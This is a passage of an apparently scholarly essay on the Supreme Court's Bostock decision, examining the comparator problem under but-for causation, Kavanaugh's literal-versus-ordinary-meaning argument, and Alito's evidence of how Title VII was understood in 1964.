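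Alito could rely on his point about stereotypes, that it matters whether an employer would tolerate the same trait in the other sex. This employer tolerates men who want to be mechanics, so the woman wins. But Clayton County tolerated women who were attracted to men, so by the same reasoning Bostock should win too. To treat the two cases differently, Alito has to describe the woman's trait specifically, as wanting a particular job, and Bostock's abstractly, as wanting a partner of his own sex, and he needs some reason for the difference.

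Gorsuch also gave the example of opening a window on a pleasant day because your house is too warm. The cool air outside and the heat inside are both but-for causes, even though you would also have opened the window if it had been cold inside and warm outside. You could truthfully say that you opened it because of the difference in temperature, but it would still be true that you opened it because it was cool outside. Similarly, even if the employer's motive is accurately described as an objection to same-sex attraction, Alito's argument works only if that description rules out the employee's sex as a further reason.

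The interracial case is harder for Alito, as he recognized. The Eleventh Circuit in 1986 and the Second Circuit in 2008 had held that Title VII forbids discrimination against employees in interracial relationships. An employer with a policy against such relationships acts against employees whose race differs from their partner's. If a court changes the employee's race but keeps the relationship interracial, the result stays the same. Alito asked how an employer who is willing to hire both black and white people, and who applies the same rule to all of them, could be discriminating because of "such individual's race". If history is set aside, he wrote, it is "not easy to see" how the decisions fit the terms of the statute.

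Justice Alito argued that prohibitions on "race-mixing" grew out of bigotry against a particular race and helped maintain a hierarchy that marked black people as inferior, so discrimination on this ground is a core form of race discrimination. Discrimination because of sexual orientation, he argued, has no historical tie to a project of subjugating men or women, so an employer who practices it might be homophobic but is not sexist.

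This concedes a lot for an opinion that claims to defeat the majority on the bare words. Title VII uses the same phrase, "because of such individual's", for race and sex. If Alito's comparator gives the wrong answer for race until a judge consults history, he did not derive it from the words alone. Alito was consistent, because he thought judges should consult history and faulted the majority for its "blinkered approach". But his argument then depends on a disputed account of the past. Kavanaugh supported Alito's account, writing that "Seneca Falls was not Stonewall", by which he meant that the movements for women's rights and gay rights have separate histories. Koppelman, by contrast, has compared discrimination against gay people with bans on interracial relationships since he published a student note on the subject in 1988.

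### Reasons for choosing one comparator

Koppelman does not think the choice is difficult. He argues that an employee who dates women is "homosexual" only if that employee is a woman, so an employer cannot penalize homosexuality without treating someone worse because of sex. Several scholars have generalized this into a rule that favors plaintiffs. Under this rule, a plaintiff needs only one suitable comparator of the other sex whom the employer would have treated better, even if another comparator would have fared just as badly as the plaintiff.

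Berman and Krishnamurthi (2021), two law professors who think the result in *Bostock* was probably correct as law, give the most detailed criticism of that rule. In *Bostock Was Bogus*, they argue that Gorsuch misused the but-for test, starting from the difference between a but-for cause and a motive. In their example, Libby, a member of the Libertarian Party, stops at a party meeting on the way to dinner and reaches the restaurant just after someone else has taken the last table. Libby would have been seated if Libby had not been a Libertarian. But the restaurant did not turn Libby away for being a Libertarian, because it knew nothing of Libby's politics. They read Title VII as concerning only what motivated the employer.

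They then point out that Bostock is a man, is gay and is attracted to men. A court that changes the first fact must change one of the others, and they illustrate the choice with a man they call Costock. His boss, a fervent University of Georgia football fan, fires him for supporting Alabama. No girl in Costock's fourth-grade class grew up to support Alabama, so his lawyer argues that a female Costock from that class would have supported Georgia and kept her job, and that sex was therefore a but-for cause of the firing. The argument is silly, and they think this is because, when changing one fact forces a change in another, one must keep the facts known to have motivated the actor and change those that probably did not. The boss cared about football and not about the class, so the female Costock must be an Alabama fan.

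By the same principle, the female Bostock must be gay. The Supreme Court assumed that the county had fired Bostock for his sexual orientation, and there was no reason to think the county objected to attraction to men as such. Berman and Krishnamurthi deny only that a policy applied consistently against all gay employees is sex discrimination under the but-for test. They do not insist that the county would have fired a lesbian. If it would have kept her, it discriminated because of sex, as the employers conceded.

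The Costock example defeats the rule that any favorable comparator will do, but it is less certain that the example carries over to Bostock. Katie Eyer, whose *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* (2021) defends the but-for principle, pointed out to Berman and Krishnamurthi that sex is connected to orientation by definition but to football in Costock's class only by accident. They replied that anyone who relies on this difference must explain why it matters.

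One possible explanation is that supporting Alabama is the same trait in a man and a woman, whereas same-sex attraction is defined partly by the person's own sex, which is the fact the test is supposed to vary. To keep same-sex attraction constant while changing Bostock's sex, one also has to change whom he is attracted to.

The principle also depends on how the court first describes the employer's motive. If the court accepts the claim of the employer in Gorsuch's example that it rejected the would-be mechanic for flouting gender roles, it must hold her nonconformity constant under the principle, and she loses. Berman and Krishnamurthi could say that the employer's real reason was that she was a woman seeking a man's job, but a plaintiff in Bostock's position could redescribe the county's reason in the same way.

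Koppelman made a similar objection in a reply, *Bostock and Textualism*. He argued that, by their logic, a woman could be imprisoned for something that only men may do, yet not be punished because of her sex. In a shorter piece, *Bostock and textualism* (2023), he added that parallel acts of discrimination do not balance out, and that if they did, employers could nullify the statute. He attributed the mistake partly to the "linguistic happenstance" that English has a separate word for homosexuality. If English also had an everyday word for a person who applies for a job associated with the other sex, the defense about mechanics and secretaries might sound more natural, but it would be no stronger.

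Gorsuch's comparator also has an awkward consequence, because it protects gay employees but appears to leave bisexual employees unprotected. Dana, a man who dates both men and women, is fired for being bisexual. If Dana were a woman who dated both men and women, she would also be bisexual and the same employer would fire her, so sex is not a but-for cause. Berman and Krishnamurthi treat this result as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. A plaintiff could answer that the employer objects to Dana's attraction to men, which it would accept in a woman. That answer is plausible, but it requires dividing Dana's bisexuality into parts that the employer may never have considered separately. *Sex Discrimination Formalism*, a law review article on developments since the ruling, argues more generally that "formal equality" in practice covers at least three distinct tests, which give different results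 on issues including discrimination against bisexual people.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, doubt that any principle of causation could determine which comparator to use. The majority described Bostock as a man attracted to men, and Alito described him as a person attracted to the same sex. In their view, these describe one feature at two levels of abstraction, and neither is more accurate, even as an account of what mattered to the employer. They accuse Alito of circularity for acknowledging a battle of labels and then declaring his own label the right one.

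They contrast discrimination law with the law of accidents, from which the Supreme Court borrowed the but-for test. Suppose a driver going 65 miles an hour in a 25-mile zone hits a child at a crosswalk. To decide whether the speed caused the injury, a court has to imagine the driver doing something else. The child would still be hurt at 70 miles an hour, but the court imagines 25 because that is what the law required. It uses the driver's legal duty to choose the comparison before it asks about causation. In *Bostock* the justices asked what would have happened if the employee had been of the other sex, and used the answer to decide whether the employer had done anything wrong. They had no prior account of the employer's duty to guide their choice of comparison.

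Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that courts need such an account first. They suggest asking whether a policy acted on or reinforced harmful social meanings attached to a status such as sex, or the hierarchy in which that status places people. Alito reasons in roughly this way about interracial relationships, although they would be unlikely to share his view of how sexual orientation fits in. Their proposal would explain why the employer with male mechanics and female secretaries is liable. It would also require judges to decide which social meanings are harmful, and textualists adopted their method largely to keep judges from making such decisions.

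In *Dimensional Disparate Treatment*, Eidelson (2022) tries to give textualists a rule that does not depend on a comparator. He agrees with the critics that Gorsuch's "simple test" is "vacuous" without principled criteria for what to hold constant. His alternative uses the philosophical distinction between determinable properties, such as color, and their determinates, such as red and blue. Courts usually read "because of such individual's race" as referring to determinates of race, such as being black or being white. Eidelson reads it as covering any fact about what a person is like with respect to race, including being black, being of a different race from one's spouse, and being of the same race as most of the existing staff.

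On this reading, Clayton County violated Title VII because it would have treated Bostock better if his sex had differed from that of the partners he desired. Eidelson does not need to ask how the county would have treated a woman. His account explains the interracial cases without relying on Alito's history, and it explains why an employer who never learns an applicant's race or sex can still be liable. The would-be mechanic also wins, because the employer rejected her for how her sex related to the job.

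He still has to say which relational facts belong to the dimension of sex, so Alito's complaint about things defined with reference to sex applies again. Presumably, being of the same sex as one's partner is a fact about what a person is like in respect of sex, and a record of sexual harassment is not. That distinction looks sensible in these two cases, but someone who thinks that orientation is a fact about a person's desires, and not about the person's sex, will want to know why it belongs to the dimension of sex.

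### How far the words go

The words of Title VII narrow the choice of comparator. The word "individual" rules out comparing men and women as groups. Because the same wording covers race, religion and sex, it is hard to defend a comparator for one that would produce unacceptable results for another. But the provision doesn't mention comparators or similarly situated employees, and it doesn't specify whether to describe Bostock as attracted to men or to his own sex. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann are right that, once "because of" means but-for causation, neither the text nor the nature of causation settles which possibilities to compare.

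Anyone who chooses what to hold constant therefore adds something to the text. Gorsuch's strongest argument is that courts already use the simple comparison in cases about mechanics, pension contributions and men judged not masculine enough, and that nothing in the text justifies a stricter one for gay employees. This is a good argument, but he is reasoning from settled cases to a new one, much as judges do when they have no statute to interpret. *Text Is Not Enough*, a law review article on the three opinions, takes *Bostock* as evidence that judges inevitably reason this way even when they interpret statutes. Berman and Krishnamurthi add a theory of motive. They still think the result is likely correct, but they conclude that textualism is the wrong theory of statutory interpretation.

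Eidelson stays closest to the text. He argues that textualists should ask how a reader would understand a legislature that used one general formula for several traits. They should look for an account of "because of such individual's X" that works for every trait, rather than consult their intuitions about whether firing a gay man sounds like sex discrimination. This is an argument about language, and a textualist can accept it. But it depends on a view of how ordinary readers approach legislation, which is not in the words of Title VII and which Kavanaugh, for one, would dispute.

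The majority refused to consider any evidence beyond the text because it found the text unambiguous. Alito saw that the majority would lose this justification if the labels for the comparator were evenly matched. He was right, but a tie would not mean that the employers win, because a judge would then have to consider the evidence Gorsuch set aside, starting with what English speakers understand by the whole phrase.

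## Literal meaning and ordinary meaning

Kavanaugh did not need to choose between the two comparators, because he argued that the employees should lose even if firing someone for being gay literally involves a distinction based on sex. In his view, they could win only by showing either that courts follow a statute's literal meaning when it conflicts with the ordinary meaning, or that the ordinary meaning of "discriminate because of sex" includes discrimination because of sexual orientation. He thought they had shown neither. If he was right, proving that sex was a but-for cause of Bostock's firing would not help Bostock, because the proof would rest on a meaning that courts do not enforce.

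### Kavanaugh's three premises

Literal meaning, as Kavanaugh used the term, is what a reader gets by defining each word and combining the definitions. Ordinary meaning is what competent speakers take the words to convey. His first premise is that courts follow the ordinary meaning when the two differ. A ban on "vehicles in the park" would literally cover a baby stroller, he wrote, but no good judge would apply it to one. He quoted Scalia's remark that "the good textualist is not a literalist." He argued for the rule on the grounds that citizens must be able to learn the law by reading it and can hold legislators to account only for laws they can understand.

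Justice Kavanaugh cited several cases in which the Court had chosen ordinary meaning over literal meaning. In 1889 the Court held that beans are not "seeds" in commerce, although they are in botany, and in 1893 it held that tomatoes are vegetables in common language, although botanists call them fruit. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), it held that a federal law against transporting stolen motor vehicles did not reach a stolen airplane. In 2009 it held that someone who buys drugs does not "facilitate" their distribution, and in 2011 that "personnel rules" are rules about human resources, not all the rules that personnel must follow.

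The second premise extends the principle from single words to phrases. An "American flag" could be any flag made in America, and a "three-pointer" could be a field goal in football, but people don't use the expressions that way. Kavanaugh relied most on *FCC v. AT&T* (2011). AT&T had argued that the Freedom of Information Act's protection of "personal privacy" covered corporations, because the legal definition of "person" includes them. Roberts, writing for the Court, replied that two words together can mean something more particular than either does alone. His example was that a golden cup is made of gold or looks like it, but a golden boy is charming, lucky and talented. "Personal privacy" likewise suggests human concerns rather than those of a company like AT&T. Kavanaugh called this passage "exactly on point", though Roberts joined Gorsuch in *Bostock*.

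The third premise is that "discriminate because of sex", as a whole phrase, does not cover discrimination because of sexual orientation. The justices disagreed only about this premise, since the Supreme Court's opinions all accept the first two. Gorsuch wrote that judges must be alert to the possibility that a phrase ordinarily means something different from its words taken individually or literally, and he too cited *McBoyle*. He added *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), which depended on the meaning of "contracts of employment" in an old statute. Today the phrase seems to cover only contracts with employees, but when Congress enacted the statute, people also used it for contracts with independent contractors. The ordinary meaning of a phrase can therefore be wider or narrower than a modern reader expects.

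### The evidence of usage

Kavanaugh supported his third premise with evidence of how people talk and how lawmakers write. In ordinary speech, he argued, Bostock and Zarda lost their jobs because they were gay, not because they were men. Human resources departments, sports leagues and advocacy groups all distinguish sexual orientation discrimination from sex discrimination, and so do the federal laws that list sexual orientation separately. He also cited the failed bills to amend Title VII as examples of American usage, not as evidence of what Congress had intended.

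Some of the objections to these texts do not apply when they are treated as samples of usage. A text drafted in 1998 cannot show what Congress had in mind in 1964, but it is some evidence of what the words meant then if, as Kavanaugh believed, their meaning had not changed. The bills also go back further than the enacted laws. One from 1974 would have inserted "sexual orientation" after "sex" in Title VII and defined it as "choice of sexual partner according to gender". Kavanaugh could cite the insertion, and Gorsuch the definition, since it explains the new term by referring to gender.

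The executive branch and the states followed the same pattern. President Nixon's 1969 order banned sex discrimination in federal employment. When President Clinton protected gay federal employees in 1998, he added sexual orientation as a new ground and did not suggest that the earlier order had already covered it. Most states protect gay workers, some only in public employment, and almost all of these states list sexual orientation separately from sex. Kavanaugh acknowledged two exceptions in a footnote. Wisconsin's employment statute defines discrimination because of sex to include discrimination because of sexual orientation, and a 2019 directive in Michigan defines "sex" similarly for public employees.

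Kavanaugh's last evidence came from the Court's own cases. Since 1971 the justices have applied demanding scrutiny to laws that classify people by sex. Five major constitutional cases on gay rights, from *Bowers v. Hardwick* in 1986 to *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015, would have been far easier to decide if discrimination against gay people were a form of sex discrimination. By his account, none of the nineteen justices who took part in those cases even hinted at the idea. The idea was available to them, since Koppelman lists a scholars' brief in *Obergefell* among earlier contributions to the debate.

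Kavanaugh's evidence convincingly shows that Americans usually treat sexual orientation discrimination and sex discrimination as separate concepts, which Gorsuch had conceded. But Kavanaugh also needed to show that the first is "not a form of" the second. Separate listing is weaker evidence of that, because people often list overlapping things to leave no doubt. Title VII itself lists race, color and national origin separately, and a single act of bigotry can easily violate more than one of those prohibitions.

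Some of the lists are stronger evidence than others. Delaware forbids discrimination because of "sex (including pregnancy), sexual orientation" and other traits. The drafters marked pregnancy as part of sex but listed sexual orientation separately, which suggests that they did not consider it part of sex. Even so, they may have listed it only to guard against the federal courts' narrow reading of "sex".

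### How a phrase can mean less than its words

A language is compositional if the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* describes several arguments that purport to show natural languages must be compositional, because people could not otherwise have the linguistic abilities they do. The standard example is our ability to understand sentences we have never met before. Gorsuch's procedure of defining the words and then combining them is therefore reasonable, since that is how anybody starts to interpret an unfamiliar sentence. Someone who claims that a phrase has a special meaning beyond that of its parts has to show it.

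Idioms are the clearest exceptions. Nobody could work out the meaning of "of course" or "cut the mustard" from the separate words. About a month before the decision, James Phillips argued in *The Overlooked Textual Evidence in the Title VII Cases* that "discriminate against ... because of" some trait had become a single unit of this kind by 1964. He compared his approach to the trademark rule that courts judge a composite mark as a whole. He mistakenly used "compositionality" to mean that a phrase is often more or less than the sum of its parts, which is nearly the reverse of the term's usual sense, but this does not affect his claim about the phrase.

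Kavanaugh's examples support his argument less than they seem to. *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* (Watson 2021) points out that "cold war" and "washing machine", two of these examples, are compound words that would probably have their own dictionary entries. "Discriminate because of sex" is an ordinary phrase that a speaker puts together from its parts, so the special meanings of such compounds do not suggest that it has one.

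Watson finds a better model for Kavanaugh in pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context contributes to what people communicate. Semantics studies the meanings that words and grammar supply on their own. If a friend invites you to a party and you reply "I have nothing to wear", the sentence by itself means that you own no clothes you could put on, but your friend understands that you have nothing suitable for the party. Philosophers of language call what context adds here pragmatic enrichment. A textualist looks for the addition that a reasonable hearer would make, whatever the speaker privately had in mind.

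Context can also select one of several related senses of a word. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the law imposed a longer sentence on anyone who "uses a firearm" in a drug crime. The Court held that the longer sentence applied, because a person can use a gun in many ways. Scalia dissented. Someone who asks whether you use a cane, he wrote, wants to know if you walk with one, not if you have your grandfather's on display in the hall. Both senses of "use" are good English, and dictionaries and grammar cannot determine which one applies in the statute.

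Solum (2025), in *Pragmatics and Textualism*, argues more generally that good textualists have to consider context, because without it statutes would be "pervasively ambiguous, sparse, and incomplete". The words of the sign in the park, for example, do not settle whether a toy truck or a decommissioned tank on a plinth is a vehicle in the relevant sense, but most visitors would have a view. If public meaning is what the text communicates to the public, it must include what people infer from context as well as the semantics. Tobia and Waldon (2026), in *Linguistics and Textualism*, cite Solum among the more sophisticated textualists who reject reading a statute as a set of isolated words. They add that linguistics does not always favor one interpretation and may instead make an interpreter more confident that a statute is indeterminate.

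Pragmatics thus supports Kavanaugh's first two premises but does not establish the third. Context sometimes leaves the meaning of the words unchanged. Watson notes that this happens more often with statutes than in conversation. Legislators spell out more of what they mean because some of a statute's readers are looking for loopholes, whereas friends try to understand one another. Context may even favor the employees, if Eidelson is right about how readers understand a general formula that covers several traits.

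### What a fired employee would say

Gorsuch called the appeal to everyday conversation perhaps the employers' most intuitive argument. If a friend asked Bostock why he had lost his job, he would probably answer that it was because he was gay. Gorsuch reasoned that speakers mention what seems most relevant or informative to the listener, and that listing every but-for cause would be "tiring at best".

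He supported this with the 1971 case against Martin Marietta. A woman turned away under the company's policy might well have told her friends it was because she had young children. She probably would not have said it was because she was a woman, since the company hired many women. The Court still treated the policy as discrimination because of sex.

This is a good reply to the argument as Gorsuch described it, because people can leave out a cause without denying it. Someone who says she missed a flight because of traffic has not denied that she also left home late. Kavanaugh treated the majority's concession about what Bostock would tell his friends as an admission about ordinary meaning, but on Gorsuch's account it shows only which cause Bostock would mention.

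Kavanaugh had a fair point about consistency, however. He cited several decisions in which the Court had used common speech to interpret a statute, including *Henson v. Santander Consumer USA* (2017), where Gorsuch himself had used a conversation between friends to show what a phrase ordinarily means. Gorsuch could distinguish *Henson* because the conversation there showed what a phrase conveys, whereas common speech in *Bostock* shows which of several causes a speaker chooses to mention. But that distinction holds only if "because of" in the statute covers the causes that speakers leave out, and Gorsuch had based that reading on precedent, not conversation.

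What people would deny is a harder test than what they would leave unsaid. If the friend asked Bostock directly whether the county fired him because he is a man, he might well say no. Ida Phillips, once she learned that Martin Marietta hired fathers of small children, would more probably say yes if asked whether it turned her down because she was a woman. A wish to be brief does not explain a "no" as easily as it explains silence, although people also deny a cause when they only mean that it was unimportant. Neither justice had evidence about this beyond his own sense of how people use English, though researchers have since put similar questions to ordinary readers.

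### Strollers and ostriches

Koppelman thinks the dissenters' reading depends on confusing a category with its prototype, the example that first comes to mind. The word "bird" brings to mind an animal that flies, but an ostrich, which does not fly, is still a bird. Similarly, "discrimination because of sex" brings to mind an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is a woman. Koppelman argues that lawyers apply the full definition of a term, including its unusual members. He accuses Alito and two appeals court judges of reasoning that because "sex" and "sexual orientation" have different meanings, one cannot include the other. By that logic, he writes, ostriches are not birds, because nobody uses "ostrich" and "bird" interchangeably.

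The Court had faced this kind of argument in *Oncale*, where a man alleged that his male co-workers had harassed him. His employer urged the justices not to read Title VII "literally", because such harassment was far from the "paradigm case" of an employer rejecting a qualified woman for being female. Scalia rejected the argument in his opinion for a unanimous Court.

This objection applies less to Kavanaugh than to Alito. Kavanaugh wrote that sexual harassment of an employee because of her sex is discrimination because of sex, and so is discrimination against men, even if some who voted for the statute had not meant to cover it. He therefore accepted that the statute covers some atypical cases. But he claimed that people who know English recognize these as sex discrimination and do not recognize firing a man for being gay as sex discrimination.

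The ostrich analogy also assumes what is in dispute. People who hesitate to call an ostrich a bird agree that it is one when someone reminds them what a bird is. But a park visitor can know that a dictionary defines "vehicle" as a means of carrying people or goods, agree that a stroller carries a baby, and still be certain that the sign does not prohibit strollers. Koppelman therefore has to show more than that firing a gay employee satisfies the definitions of all the words, because a stroller satisfies a definition of "vehicle" too.

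But the stroller example differs from *Bostock*, because part of the reason we exclude strollers is surely that banning them from a park would be pointless. In a footnote, Kavanaugh treated the rule that courts avoid absurd results as a way of finding ordinary meaning, not as an exception to it. In *Pragmatic Textualism*, Slocum and Tobia (2025) go further and argue that consequences help determine a statute's linguistic meaning, which would make a separate rule against absurdity almost unnecessary. Nobody in *Bostock* argued that protecting gay employees would be absurd, and Kavanaugh thought the policy case for it was strong. He therefore had to show from usage alone that the phrase's ordinary meaning is narrower than its literal meaning.

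*McBoyle* is closer to what he needed, since punishing people who steal airplanes is not absurd. The Court reasoned that in everyday speech "vehicle" calls up a picture of something moving on land. That sounds very much like the reliance on prototypes that Koppelman objects to, yet Gorsuch cited the decision with approval, describing it as resting on contextual clues as well as everyday speech. *McBoyle* also concerned a criminal statute, and courts have a special reason to read criminal statutes narrowly, because people should have fair warning of what could send them to prison. The Court has evidently confined some words to their typical cases and applied others, including those of Title VII in *Oncale*, to far from typical ones. Neither *Bostock* opinion offers a rule for deciding how to treat a given word.

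### The missing definition

Finally, Gorsuch replied that the dissents offered no alternative account of what the statute's terms mean, "either when viewed individually or in the aggregate". In *McBoyle* the Court could state the narrower meaning, a vehicle that moves on land, but Kavanaugh stated only what his phrase excludes.

If the phrase is narrower than Gorsuch thought, the restriction presumably comes from the words "discriminate against". It does not come from "sex", because the majority had already adopted the employers' definition of that word. "Because of" could mean "mainly because of", but then Martin Marietta could have defended its policy as one about motherhood. The dissents did not define "discriminate against", but two writers have tried to.

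Watson offers an argument on Kavanaugh's behalf, without endorsing it. "Discriminate" can refer to any adverse difference in treatment, or more narrowly to treatment that disadvantages one social group relative to another. Under the narrower sense, Title VII forbids adverse actions against an individual that disadvantage women relative to men, or men relative to women. A policy of firing gay men and lesbians alike does not obviously do that. Watson complains that the majority gave hardly any argument from context for preferring the broad sense. Gorsuch had pointed to the word "individual", but Watson replies that a law that gives individuals a right to sue will naturally mention individuals, whichever kind of discrimination they allege.

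That reply seems too quick. The statute uses "individual" to describe the wrong itself, and the Court relied on that wording in *Manhart*, the 1978 pension case. The narrow sense is also hard to apply to the Martin Marietta policy, which hurt mothers relative to fathers while the company favored women overall. Whether the policy disadvantaged women depends on which women and men we compare, so the problem of choosing a comparator arises for groups too. And an employer who punished unfeminine women and unmasculine men equally might escape liability. Watson suspects that the dissenters kept silent for strategic reasons, because no reading both supports their result and fits easily with the Court's precedents.

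James Phillips proposed that discriminating against someone because of sex means acting on prejudice, or unfair beliefs or attitudes about some or all women, or some or all men. Some dictionary definitions that Gorsuch did not mention support this reading. A 1963 dictionary, for example, defines "discriminate" as acting toward someone "with partiality or prejudice". Phillips also relied on a database of texts from the period, and Alito cited his study. On this reading, an employer who objects to same-sex relationships for everybody, without holding any particular view about women or men, does not violate the statute.

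*Manhart* is also hard to reconcile with this reading, because the generalization about women's longevity was true. Phillips kept it within his definition by calling it "unduly (unfairly) rough". But the same dictionaries define prejudice as an opinion formed without knowledge or reason, which does not describe an actuarial table well. If "prejudice" covers accurate statistics, it no longer has the everyday meaning that made the reading appealing. Koppelman adds that judges would have to decide by gut instinct alone which beliefs about men and women are unfair, and he finds it odd that anyone would recommend this as judicial restraint.

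Both proposals face a further difficulty. The clause that most directly covers Bostock makes it unlawful "to discharge any individual" because of sex. The words "discriminate against" come later, after "otherwise". The employers argued that "otherwise" means the earlier verbs also require discrimination, and Gorsuch accepted this for the sake of argument. Kavanaugh noted that the employees did not dispute it. He was entitled to rely on that in deciding the case, but a reader who does not accept the employers' argument could say that firing someone because of sex is unlawful whatever "discriminate" means.

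Kavanaugh may still have been right about the phrase's ordinary meaning, because speakers can reliably sense what a phrase covers without being able to define it. People know that the sign does not prohibit strollers even if they cannot define the kind of vehicle it does prohibit. But a judge must also decide the next case by the same rule. Without a definition, lower courts would have learned from Kavanaugh that the phrase does not cover sexual orientation, but not why it covers motherhood and longevity.

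### Whether the majority's reading is literal

Textualists use "literal" as an accusation, and all of them deny being literalists. Gorsuch never described his reading as literal. He wrote that the dissenters could call the but-for test "wooden or literal" if they liked, but that it was the law. Watson points out that nobody has ever been a pure literalist, because to interpret a statute a reader must at least know that a legislature wrote it to make law, and that is already context. Literalism in practice is a matter of degree. Watson calls the majority literalist in a limited sense, because it adopted one meaning of "discriminate" without using context to defend the choice. Watson thinks this makes a hard case look easier than it is.

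Some of the majority's defenders are comfortable with the word "literal". Koppelman complains that the dissenters use cultural background to defeat the law's "literal command". Grove calls the majority's approach formalistic textualism, a more neutral term for much the same thing.

Kavanaugh's examples use "literal" for several different contrasts, and in each case the word simply names the meaning that the court rejected. Beans and tomatoes have a botanical classification and a commercial or culinary one, and the commercial meaning of "vegetable" is no less literal than the botanical meaning of "fruit". The stroller example contrasts a broad sense with a narrow one, and the "American flag" example contrasts separate words with a fixed expression.

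The distinction between literal and ordinary meaning fits "because of" especially badly. Reading the phrase to cover any firing that would not have happened but for the employee's sex is no more literal than reading it to require that sex be the main reason. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh's disagreement on this point is better described as one between legal and everyday usage. Basile (2024), in *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning*, distinguishes two terms that courts often use interchangeably. The ordinary meaning of a text is what it would convey to a reasonable user of English in everyday communication, while calling its meaning plain is a judgment that what it conveys in context is clear. A legal term can therefore have a meaning that is plain to lawyers but not ordinary.

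Capparelli (2021), in *In Search of Ordinary Meaning*, defends Gorsuch on roughly these terms. Capparelli would let judges build the meaning of a phrase from its separate words when the Court has already defined those words consistently in the same statute. The more the definitions vary, or the further a judge has to look to find them, the more the judge should check the result against context. Capparelli thinks Gorsuch passes this test because he worked from a small set of the Court's Title VII decisions. The proposal would restrain judges by preventing them from picking whichever dictionary definition suited them. It is less persuasive as a way of finding what the public understood, since few people read the Court's opinions. Also, *Nassar* had taken its account of "because of" partly from *Gross*, which interpreted a different statute.

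Much therefore depends on whose understanding counts. Solum defines a statute's plain meaning as the content it communicates to its "primary intended readership" when the legislature enacts and publishes it. If Title VII's primary readers were lawyers and judges, they could naturally have read "because of" in its but-for sense, whereas if they were employers and employees, everyday usage is a better guide to what they understood. Either way, they were reading in 1964, and their understanding of the sentence would have depended on their beliefs about women, work and homosexuality as well as on their knowledge of English.

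## What readers in 1964 understood, and whether it matters

In his dissent, Alito asked readers to imagine a group of average Americans who studied the civil rights bill in 1964 to tell their representatives what they thought of it. He was sure that they would not have understood a ban on discrimination because of sex to protect gay or transgender employees. Gorsuch disputed little of this, and he and Alito disagreed mainly about what it proves.

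What the words of Title VII meant in 1964 is distinct from what people then expected the statute to cover (its expected applications) and from what the legislators who passed it intended. The words "any individual" plainly included men, but a lawsuit by a man may not have been an expected application. The legislators' intentions are even less clear. Representative Howard Smith, who proposed adding sex to the bill, strongly opposed the bill, and on some accounts he hoped the addition would defeat it. More recent historians, whom Alito cited, connect the amendment with the women's rights campaign of the time. But even if Smith did want to defeat the bill, nobody would say that his motive changes what "sex" means.

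All three opinions treat only the statute's meaning as law. Expectations and intentions can still be evidence of that meaning, and Gorsuch accepted that the drafters' understanding sometimes helps show how people used a word. A widely shared expectation can help in the same way. If every visitor to a park assumes that a sign does not apply to strollers, they have probably understood the sign.

### Alito's picture of 1964

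Alito wrote that dictionaries are only one kind of evidence of how ordinary people would have understood a statute. He relied on two other textualists. John Manning argues that we can make sense of what others say only by placing it in its "social and linguistic context", because language depends on conventions that speakers and listeners share. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, describes words as arbitrary signs that have meaning only to the extent that writers and readers understand them alike. Alito concluded that textualists have to consider a statute's social context, meaning the norms, history and shared assumptions of the people who first read it, rather than read it as if a radio telescope had picked it up from an unknown civilization.

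Some of Alito's evidence concerns the phrase "because of sex". American laws had prohibited discrimination "on account of" or "because of" sex for decades. California's constitution of 1879 used such words to open every lawful business and profession to women, and the Nineteenth Amendment used them in 1920 to give women the vote. In 1952 Congress banned discrimination "because of sex" in naturalization, and in 1961 President Kennedy asked a commission to recommend ways of overcoming job discrimination "on the basis of sex". Utah's constitution of 1895 followed its ban with a sentence explaining that male and female citizens were to enjoy all civil, political and religious rights equally. Alito inferred that by 1964 the phrase was familiar and meant equal treatment for men and women.

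The rest of Alito's evidence concerns how Americans treated gay people. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Every state except Illinois made sodomy a crime, and in the District of Columbia an act of Congress punished it with up to ten years in prison. Federal agencies could refuse to employ gay people until 1975. In 1964, Florida was finishing a six-year campaign in which it apparently revoked the certificates of at least 71 teachers and removed at least 14 university professors. He asked whether readers in 1964 could have thought that Title VII forbade private employers to do what the federal government did as official policy.

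One of Alito's examples is weaker than it looks. In *Boutilier v. INS* (1967), the Court upheld the deportation of a gay man as a person "afflicted with psychopathic personality". Alito remarked that apparently no one thought to argue that this conflicted with the ban on sex discrimination in the same immigration statute. But by Alito's own description, that ban covered naturalization, and Boutilier faced deportation, so his lawyers had little reason to raise it, whatever "because of sex" meant.

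Alito's argument about transgender employees relied more on the public's ignorance of the concept in 1964 than on its hostility. The term "gender identity" apparently first appeared in an academic article in 1964, and "transgender" dates from the early 1970s. He thought it "defies belief" that the statute's public meaning included a concept the public did not know. Yet general rules often apply to things nobody had heard of when legislators wrote the rules. Kavanaugh, who also dissented, pointed out that courts apply the Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791, to cars.

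Hostility is better evidence, but it also has limits. Congress passed Title VII to outlaw practices that many employers regarded as normal. If a practice fell outside the statute whenever banning it clashed with prevailing norms, the law would have accomplished very little. In 1964 more than a dozen states still made interracial marriage a crime, and readers there might have been just as surprised to learn that the statute protected an employee with a spouse of another race. Alito accepted that such discrimination is race discrimination.

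### Whose expectations count

Gorsuch replied that when a statute's terms are clear, an unexpected application shows only that the statute is broad. He wrote that courts consult legislative history to resolve an ambiguity, not to create one. He suspected that "expected applications" was a new name for legislative intent, since one can always say that legislators intended only the applications they foresaw.

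Gorsuch thought that renaming the argument as one about "expected applications" made matters worse. He asked how many people have to foresee an application before it counts as expected, and whether they should include people who never had a reason to consider the question. He also asked whether a court should consider only the views people held on the day of enactment or also those they reached after a few years' thought. He noted that gay and transgender employees began filing complaints not long after the law's passage, citing examples from 1969 and 1974. In 1973 a note in the *Yale Law Journal* suggested that the similarly worded Equal Rights Amendment might protect gay people. Alito answered that to call this evidence "merely feeble would be generous". It is feeble evidence of what the general public thought in 1964, but it does show that people with a reason to study the words could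 find this reading in them long before the courts did.

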